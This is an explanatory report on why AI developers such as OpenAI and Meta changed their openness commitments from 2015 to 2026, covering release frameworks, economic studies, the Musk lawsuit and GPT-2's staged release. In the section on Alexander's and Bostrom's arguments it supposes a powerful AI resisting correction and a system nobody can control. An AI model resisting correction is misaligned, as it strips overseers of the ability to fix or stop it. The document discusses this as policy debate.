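# Why AI developers changed their openness commitments, 2015 to 2026

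## What developers can release or withhold, and how to test their reasons

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide with each new model how much of it to share. Some publish their research or let anyone download the model, while others sell access and keep the rest private. Several of the best-known developers have changed course. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world (Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2026). OpenAI released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. From GPT-3 onwards, the company kept the weights of its main models private, but in August 2025 it also released gpt-oss, a family of downloadable models. Meta let the public download its Llama models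 through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites both companies as examples of developers whose openness varies across products and over time.

Company officials, critics and economists have attributed changes in openness to four causes: safety concerns, the need for revenue, competition among developers, and government pressure. Each cause would leave a different pattern of dates and documents, though these patterns often overlap.

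### What a developer can open

Developers make many separate decisions about what to release, rather than a single choice between "open" and "closed". *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a developer can release or withhold, and sorts them into three classes, each of which includes the one before.

| Class | What the developer releases under open licences |
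|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report or paper, evaluation results, model card, data card; sample outputs if it wishes |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training and testing, code for running the model, evaluation code and data, supporting libraries |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data-processing code and weights saved partway through training; metadata if it wishes |

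A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Some developers publish a longer version, called a system card, that also covers risks and safety tests. A data card summarises the training data.

White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness, which people often conflate. Completeness is how many of a model's components the developer releases, and openness is whether the licence on each component lets people use, change and redistribute it freely. White and colleagues count GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, as open because it was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. They class BLOOM, from the BigScience project, as only "source-available" because its licence restricts use, and the licence of Meta's Llama 2 fails the openness test for the same reason. Some licences also forbid distillation, which means training another model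 on the first one's outputs. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 percent of models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, had no licence at all.

Access through an API (application programming interface) falls outside this scheme. The developer keeps the weights, runs the model on machines it owns or rents, and sets the terms on which customers use it over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, turn customers away or withdraw the model. Under restricted access, it admits only customers that it or a government has approved. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, by model size or user group, and watches for harm between steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

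A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls permanently. Anyone can copy the file, and the developer can neither recall it nor see what people do with it. A company that becomes less open therefore usually withholds its next model, or offers it only as a service, rather than closing one it has already released.

A company can also have different release policies for different models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists a selection of 23 organisations and marks 21 as offering open weights. Anthropic is one of the two exceptions. OpenAI and Google are among the 21, although both keep their flagship models closed. A company can therefore change its policy a great deal, by changing which models it opens, and still be marked as offering open weights.

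### Open weights and open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, a system counts as open source if its terms let people use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the right materials, so the developer must also supply three things:

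- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must cover even data the developer cannot share, including its source and how the developer selected and filtered it.

The same conditions apply to parts of a system. A developer who wants to call its weights "open source" must release the code and data information behind them. If it lets anyone download the weights but doesn't release those materials, the weights are open weights, whatever the licence. The Open Source Initiative points out that outsiders with only the weights can run a model and fine-tune it (train it further for their own purpose), but cannot repeat the original training or trace a bias to its source.

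Few commercial models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. In January 2025 slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025), the Initiative gave EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo as examples of open-source AI and said that Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite did not comply. Little has changed since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

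Some critics think the definition itself is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Schneier argues that training data is the real source code of a neural network, because the data programs it, and that a definition which permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* partly answers this objection by requiring developers to share all training data that they legally can. The remaining dispute is over whether a thorough description can replace data that developers cannot legally share. It is unresolved, and the Open Source Initiative has begun a series of meetings on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

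The open-source label has legal value as well as prestige. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the European Union's AI Act exempts "open-source" models from some duties, but the term remains ambiguous. Developers therefore have a reason to claim the label with little justification, a practice critics call openwashing. Publishing only a model's weights fulfills a promise to "open source" it in the industry's loose sense, but doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

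### Commitments, habits and intentions

Only some changes of policy break a promise. An openness commitment is a developer's public statement that it will publish or release something. A habit is a run of releases without such a statement. A laboratory that publishes five papers and withholds the sixth may disappoint its readers, but it hasn't broken a promise if it never said it would publish them all. A statement of intent falls between a commitment and a habit. Phrases such as "we hope to" or "where it is safe to do so" raise an expectation but allow the company to withhold the work without breaking its word.

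In this report, a reversal is a departure from a commitment or a settled habit, towards either secrecy or openness. When a company breaks a commitment, people ask why, and the company usually has to answer. A habit can lapse without anyone explaining it, so the motive is harder to establish. Broken promises are also hard to count, because a promised model that hasn't been released may be late or may never arrive. Mozilla's September 2026 ranking of leading models put such models in a separate category, "Weights promised, not shipped".

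### What each explanation predicts

| If the cause is | The change should follow | It should ease or end when | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A measured danger, such as tests in which a model gives real help to an attacker | Tests show less danger, or defences improve | The restriction outlasts the danger, or covers harmless material |
| Revenue | The launch or growth of a paid product | The product fails, or income shifts elsewhere | The company closes a model with nothing to sell, or gives away one that sells well |
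| Competition | A change in rank: leaders close, followers open | The rank changes again | A leader opens its best model, or a follower closes |
| Government | A request, order, law or subsidy | The request or order lapses | The change came first, or stays in place afterwards |

The relevant measure of safety is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A dangerous model may add little risk if people can already download something as capable. A developer that restricts access for safety should therefore relax its restrictions as other open models catch up with its own. But its competitive lead disappears at the same time, so relaxing them then doesn't show whether its motive was safety or competition. A better test is to check whether the safety reason applies to each component withheld. If the weights are dangerous, the developer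 has a reason to withhold them, and perhaps the training method, but no obvious reason to withhold a description of its safety tests.

Revenue and competition are easy to confuse as motives, because a company with a lead usually has customers too. Two situations show the difference. A laboratory with no product may keep its methods secret to protect a lead, so its motive is competition rather than revenue. A company with a healthy paid business may give a model away to undercut a stronger rival, even though this works against its own sales.

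A government may ask a developer to withhold a model or reward it for opening one. The developer can also respond to a rule on openness by changing something else, such as its price. In the theoretical model of Xu and colleagues, an order to open fully can lead a dominant developer to raise its fee, which can leave customers doing less with the AI model than before the order.

### The economics of giving a model away

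Training a leading model is expensive, and some companies keep their models closed to help cover the cost, according to an article from MIT Sloan. They can also charge high markups because the market has few sellers. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) lists the income at stake: API fees, subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT, and charges for customising a model with a client's data. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and compete for that business.

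A developer that releases a model's weights can still earn money from it. Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models but charges customers who run them on its cloud. A free model can also raise demand for the developer's other products. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". When a model is widely adopted, outside developers find faults, publish techniques and build tools that its owner can use in the next one. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models by August 2026. Openness also helps with hiring, because many researchers want colleagues elsewhere to see and use their work.

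The following figures are invented, and show how one sum can give two companies opposite advice.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Present sales of access to the model | 2,000 | 50 |
| Sales lost if the weights are free (40 percent) | −800 | −20 |
| Gain in hosting and other products | +150 | +60 |
| Value of outside improvements and wider adoption | +120 | +50 |
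| Savings in recruitment | +30 | +10 |
| Net effect of opening | −500 | +100 |

The leader should close, even though it would gain more than the follower on every line except the one for lost sales. The follower should open, but only while it stays small. If its gains hold steady at $120 million, they cover the loss of 40 percent of its sales until sales reach $300 million. Beyond that point, the same managers would do better to close, even if their opinions about openness hadn't changed.

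The example treats customers as passive, but in Xu and colleagues' model they can learn from experience and switch developers. An established developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness, a second company adapts the developer's AI model for an application, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness here means making technical information and tools public, so the developer can still charge a fee. It makes the first AI model cheaper to adapt, but also lowers the cost of switching to the rival later. Experience with the first AI model, however, favours staying.

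Where that experience counts for little, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. Where it counts for more, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make leaving harder. Where it counts for a great deal, the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though not completely, because the customer's own know-how now discourages it from leaving. Openness falls and then rises as lock-in grows. These results come from assumptions rather than company records, but they imply that "leaders close, followers open" is a tendency with exceptions. Habibi (2025) derived another exception, in which a company's inclination to open its model first rises and then falls with its size, measured by its share of the applications that could use the model.

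### What the economic studies found

Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, tried to estimate whether companies gain or lose on balance by opening their models. They assembled monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, and scored each model on the availability of its weights, the terms of its licence, how much its owner disclosed about data and architecture, and how freely others could fine-tune and run it. They measured demand by counting the developers who built on each model on Hugging Face.

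More open models attracted more outside developers, but the effect weakened as quality rose. On Jamison and Yu's quality scale, the median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. Above about 0.43, greater openness was associated with lower adoption. Jamison and Yu suggest that few users can run the largest models on their own machines, so being free to do so is worth less to them. A hundred more outside developers were associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model. The short-run benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost, and Jamison and Yu could distinguish a short-run gain from zero only for Qwen. They conclude that companies open their models mainly for long-run value, because a larger community now leads to a better next model and then to more users.

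The conclusion is plausible, but the estimate behind it is fragile. Jamison and Yu calculated the costs of openness by assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the owner, then used those costs to estimate the same value at 0.03. They report that repeating the procedure to reconcile the two figures was numerically unstable. They also inferred the costs from the companies' choices, assuming that the companies chose well, so their estimate of long-run value may include the effects of motives missing from the model, such as conviction or government encouragement. The most important limitation is that every model in the sample had downloadable weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones and leaves out the companies that stayed closed.

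When developers choose between open and closed models, the prediction about rank has some support. According to Jamison and Yu, Habibi's empirical work shows that developers may have less incentive to open a model as it nears the frontier, meaning the best models of the day. Mozilla's snapshot of a widely used index on 1 September 2026 fits this pattern, with the top four models closed and the next four open. But the best models also sell for the most and may be the most dangerous, so developers motivated by revenue or safety would also keep them closed.

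Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, studied how investors responded to AI model releases. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren extended the sample to 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025 (23 open-weight and 24 closed) and tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Relative to trend, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect nearly disappeared.

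The gap between the two groups held up in most checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. Neither a model's performance nor its distance from the frontier explained the gap, and results for open models did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other developers. The gap may arise because open models lead many more firms to borrow and invest in their own systems, though Björkegren does not claim to have established this. The sample is small, and the result depends on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bond markets. If the result is right, investors think the choice between open and closed models matters economically, but this is not direct evidence of why any developer chose as it did.

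### Weighing evidence about motives

The best evidence of a motive is an internal document from the time of the decision, such as an email, board minutes or a planning memo, because people wrote it for colleagues before they knew how things would turn out. But these documents often become public through lawsuits or leaks, and whoever releases them chooses which pages to show.

A public statement from the time ranks second. It records what the company said and when, but the company wrote it with customers, regulators and rivals in mind. Later accounts, in interviews or testimony, rank third because the speakers know the outcome and may have a reputation or a court case to protect. Outside inference, which includes arguments from timing and all the economic studies above, ranks last.

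This ranking has exceptions. An executive who admits an unflattering motive is more credible than one who claims a noble motive. Dates can also disprove a public statement, as when a company blames a decision on a government order issued months later.

Even good evidence for one cause seldom rules out the others. Suppose the invented leader's staff also expect a release to do harm that they value at $100 million a year. The net effect of release falls from −$500 million to −$600 million, and the company withholds either way. Its safety team may be sincere, but an outsider still cannot tell whether safety affected the decision. For the follower, which stands to gain $100 million from release, an expected harm of $150 million would change the decision. Safety motives are therefore easiest to detect where commercial interest favours release, and government pressure where a company gives up something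 it had reason to keep.

The causes also tend to occur together, because a more capable model can do more damage, sells better, widens its owner's lead and draws more attention from officials. Björkegren notes that some observers made this point about the industry's turn to secrecy, which coincided with both warnings of harm and the first economically useful models. Different causes may also explain different parts of one release. A company can withhold the weights for fear of misuse, the architecture to slow its rivals, and the list of training data to avoid a lawsuit.

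## OpenAI's founding promise and its first qualifications, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Greg Brockman was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to join, directed the research. The founders used different wording in an interview, a blog post and a legal filing to describe how open the laboratory would be.

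Altman made the broadest promise in the interview he and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said, as quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the launch post, promised less. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", but made a firmer commitment on patents: "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". The founders stated in the certificate of incorporation, the Delaware filing that created the company, that the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

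The launch post committed OpenAI to very little. OpenAI promised only to encourage its researchers to publish, so it could keep its word even if none of them did. The promise to share any patents was a real commitment, but a patent requires a public description of the invention, so a laboratory that wanted to keep a method secret would not apply for one. The post did not mention model weights.

The certificate had more legal force, because a charity's directors must pursue its stated purposes and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. But "seek to" required only an effort, and "when applicable" let the directors decide when to make it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, omitted "when applicable" when she quoted the clause in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

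The founders had privately discussed exceptions before making any of these statements. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to withhold, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In the interview a few weeks later, he promised that everything would be available and did not mention the exception.

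Recruitment probably explains some of the difference. Brockman wrote in November that the launch message mainly had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Three days before the launch, Musk said more bluntly that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, but as a new laboratory it could offer freedom to publish at little expense. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 and some stock, even after a $100,000 raise the day after the launch to fend off DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

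### The email exchange of January 2016

In his essay, published six days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander imagined a race between a careful developer, who would spend years testing a powerful AI, and a careless one, who wouldn't. He argued that the careful developer could win only by knowing something the careless one didn't. If the careful developer published its findings, the careless one could use them, skip the testing and finish first, so the least cautious group would set the pace for everyone.

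Alexander thought openness made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because many people would then have similarly powerful systems and nobody could dominate. He doubted both conditions. In a "hard takeoff", AI would go from modest to superhuman ability within weeks or months, leaving no time for power to spread. A powerful system with a badly specified goal might also resist correction. He ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. He did not know that Altman had proposed one a month earlier.

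On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk the essay and asked for his response. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied that if a hard takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

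The public learned of this exchange eight years later. Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March with a post that quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most human work at least as well as people. In the post's main text, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment.

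OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but this one is still strong evidence. Sutskever wrote it to colleagues when the company had no product or lead to protect, so his safety argument for closing later is hard to dismiss as an excuse invented afterwards. His remark about recruitment is just as revealing about why OpenAI was open at first. A laboratory that publishes partly to attract staff will tend to become less open once it can hire easily, whether or not its research has become dangerous.

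OpenAI partly disclosed the exception. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine asked whether the company was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving it away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. That year OpenAI also applied to the US tax authority for charitable status. It wrote that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release its software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. The passages the Associated Press quoted contain no exception for dangerous work.

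### Bostrom's case for and against openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced several of OpenAI's founders, examined the same problem in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", which he circulated in 2016 and published in 2017. He distinguished openness about source code, science and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because their effects differ.

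Bostrom concluded that, in the short term, more openness would probably speed up AI progress and do more good than harm. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so sharing it freely spreads the benefit at almost no cost. He thought the usual objection, that inventors will invent less if they can't charge for the results, was weaker in AI than in many industries, because companies that publish also attract researchers, keep up with outside work and sell other products that benefit from the published work.

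For the long term, he considered how openness would affect the race to build an AI far more capable than people:

1. If developers share their methods, they have fewer ways to get far ahead of one another, so the leader's margin shrinks.
2. A developer with a two-year lead can pause for six months to test its system and still finish first. One with a two-month lead can't.
3. Some safety measures also make a system slower or less capable, for example by having a person approve its actions. In a close race, a developer that accepts this handicap may lose to one that doesn't.
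4. Openness therefore makes it more likely that the winner will have skipped precautions, and so that someone will switch on a system that nobody can control.

(The lengths of the leads are illustrative.)

A close race also makes it unlikely that any one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, an advantage Bostrom cited as one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But a world with several competing AI powers may be unable to stop anyone from launching a more efficient and less desirable system. He also noted that faster progress is worth more to people alive now, who might otherwise miss the benefits, than to future generations, who have more to gain from caution. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals whichever group takes priority, but had serious doubts about long-run openness on code and science.

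Bostrom's argument is compatible with Sutskever's plan to publish early and withhold research later, because the danger it describes comes from a close race near the end of development. It also makes motives harder to identify, since a laboratory protecting its lead for safety reasons will withhold the same papers as one that only wants to win. The two should behave differently once they are ahead, because a lead improves safety only if the developer uses some of it to slow down. The argument also assumes that secrecy delays rivals. If they can rediscover a method within a few months, withholding it gains little time and keeps outside researchers from finding its faults.

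### Money, rivals and the 2018 Charter

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need far more computing power than donors were paying for. In July Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. In an email that OpenAI later published, he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but according to OpenAI's 2024 account, the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

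The founders spent the second half of 2017 arguing about a for-profit company and who would control it. Musk wanted majority ownership, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. Most of their correspondence from these months is about ownership and money, but two messages sent on 31 January 2018 are directly relevant to openness.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He warned that if OpenAI went on doing research in the open, it might be "helping them out 'for free'", since Google could copy any advance and had the hardware to apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". Karpathy thought the follower in this competition had more to lose from publishing than the leader, which reverses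 the usual expectation that followers open up while leaders close.

In the second message, Brockman wrote to Musk about a chart that showed Google far ahead in papers submitted to a major conference. "We don't encourage paper writing," he explained, so OpenAI did not treat accepted papers as a measure of success. Just over two years earlier, the company had promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Brockman may have meant only that OpenAI preferred working systems and code to conference papers, and he also told Musk that the company should keep other laboratories "honest and open via leading by example". Even so, OpenAI had become less encouraging of publication before it announced any change of policy.

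In April 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its work, but predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. To try to avoid the race that Bostrom feared, it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Musk replied "Sounds fine" to a draft that Altman sent him a week before publication.

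In the Charter, OpenAI replaced its promise to encourage publication with a forecast that it would publish less. It could later cite this as fair warning, since the Charter came out before it withheld any major model. The reasons OpenAI gave match those in Sutskever's 2016 email, so its safety explanation had been consistent since then. But it gave no commercial or competitive reasons, although Sutskever and Brockman had received Karpathy's argument ten weeks earlier and Altman had begun discussing a commercial venture with Microsoft in March. That venture would have sold AI hardware and related services, which did not in itself require OpenAI to keep research secret. Even so, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal email whether donors had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

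### What the lawsuit revealed

Scott's email became public through the lawsuit Musk filed in federal court in August 2024, the version of his case that went to trial. Musk argued that he had donated about $38 million on the conditions that OpenAI remain a non-profit and be open source. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused him an emergency order in 2025 because she considered it "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. In January 2026 she found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to a jury.

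OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything or stay a non-profit forever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The certificate and the "Yup" both support him on open-sourcing. Altman's launch interview weakens his case, because Altman promised the public, with Musk taking part, that everything would be available. Musk's own record on openness is also weak. Brockman testified that Musk had planned to pursue AGI in secret at Tesla, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk founded a rival laboratory, xAI, as a for-profit company in 2023.

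KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's courtroom notes, reports two further statements about openness, though it paraphrases loosely. Brockman answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any technology while Musk was there. That can't be right as it stands, since OpenAI published code for its Baselines collection of algorithms in 2017, when Musk was still on the board. In closing arguments, according to the notes, OpenAI's side said the company had removed the open-source clause from its certificate in 2022 because it didn't want to accelerate competitors' progress. If the notes are accurate, OpenAI gave a competitive reason in court for a change it might have preferred to explain by safety, which makes the reason more credible. However, a laboratory worried about the race Bostrom described could have given the same reason.

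Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer replied that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a single year. In 2017, the founders had disagreed about how much they could raise in donations. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Brockman was also thinking about his own wealth that autumn, writing in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" These documents concern why the founders wanted a for-profit company, and a for-profit company can still publish its research.

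When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary in July 2019, it also obtained an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. Gonzalez Rogers noted that OpenAI could not open-source the model during that time. OpenAI therefore had a commercial obligation to keep the model closed, regardless of what it thought about the model's dangers.

### The verdict of May 2026

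On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, which was three years before he filed. In September 2020 he had publicly called Microsoft's exclusive licence for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, "the opposite of open".

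Musk said that the jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case" and that he would appeal, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reported. The jurors had stopped at the first question on the verdict form and did not reach the merits, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported plans for a for-profit arm, and sued only when OpenAI had become a strong competitor to xAI. The jury agreed that he had sued too late, but it did not have to decide why he had waited.

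The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk. Even if the jury had decided that question, its answer would have revealed little about the company's motives, because the case was about what conditions Musk had attached to his money and whether OpenAI had honoured them. OpenAI would have breached a condition that it keep publishing whether it stopped out of sincere fear or for money, and if nobody had promised Musk such a thing, it could have closed its research purely for profit and still won.

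## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

On 14 February 2019, ten months after predicting in its Charter that it would publish less, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2's predecessor, GPT-1, and most AI researchers at the time shared their models the same way. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest.

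### What GPT-2 could do and why OpenAI worried

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. According to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), the company trained it on the text of 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that users of the website Reddit had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. It could continue an opening sentence or two into a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

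OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It had little evidence for this yet, and its main demonstration was a version fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

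OpenAI's staff had been discussing the problem for at least a year. Some of them had worked with academics on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI, which asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. Shevlane later interviewed several of them for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how laboratories control access to their work, and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, recalled that colleagues experimented with GPT-2 during 2018, described it as "deep fakes for text", and urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections that November.

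Cameron also gave two motives that the announcement played down. One was symbolic, to "take a stance and do something different to the default". The other was to respond to Google, whose researchers had published a post about a similar system in January 2019 and listed writing "realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others were about to discuss the technology and, Cameron recalled, that "We should try and frame this". These recollections date from a year or more afterwards, but the remark about Google is credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, and it suggests that competition influenced at least the timing of the announcement.

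### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Reason OpenAI gave for releasing this much and no more, or for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions might let people produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
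| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had seen little misuse and many useful applications, and had learned from outside partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, there was no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers would gain a complete test case |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

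In February OpenAI also withheld the training data and the training code. It said it would discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not say it would release the rest. The phrase "staged release" first appeared in its May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. By November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". The February announcement is better evidence of what the company had decided at the time, and it contains no such plan. Even in August, OpenAI said only that it expected to release the full model in a few months, and that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. OpenAI had therefore not promised to release the full model, and when it did so it was returning to its earlier practice.

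### The evidence on danger

OpenAI published its evidence in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report it expanded in November. Most of the people who wrote it worked at the company, so OpenAI was largely assessing its own decision. But it also gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions of the model: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The standard agreement required partners to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and allowed OpenAI to block publication only on safety grounds.

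Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early surveys, a person picked out the most readable stories, as a propagandist might. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. The rate for the two larger versions was about 75 percent, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

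For the later survey, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Instead of a human editor, a program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. Two hundred people per version, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. With samples of that size, the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers couldn't follow the story's logic and some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

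OpenAI said that the small gain in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument from marginal risk works only because the 774-million-parameter version was already public. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the gain was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can eventually release a dangerous model even if each increase in risk is small. The survey also covered only one news event, and it measured whether people found a story credible, not whether a propaganda campaign would change their minds or cost less to run.

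If software could reliably detect GPT-2's text, release would be less risky. Solaiman and colleagues first tested a simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would score 50 percent, it was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74 percent for the largest. Those figures rose to 97 and 93 percent when GPT-2 chose each word from only its 40 most likely options, which makes the text more predictable. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning a different language model called RoBERTa, identified the largest version's text with about 95 percent accuracy.

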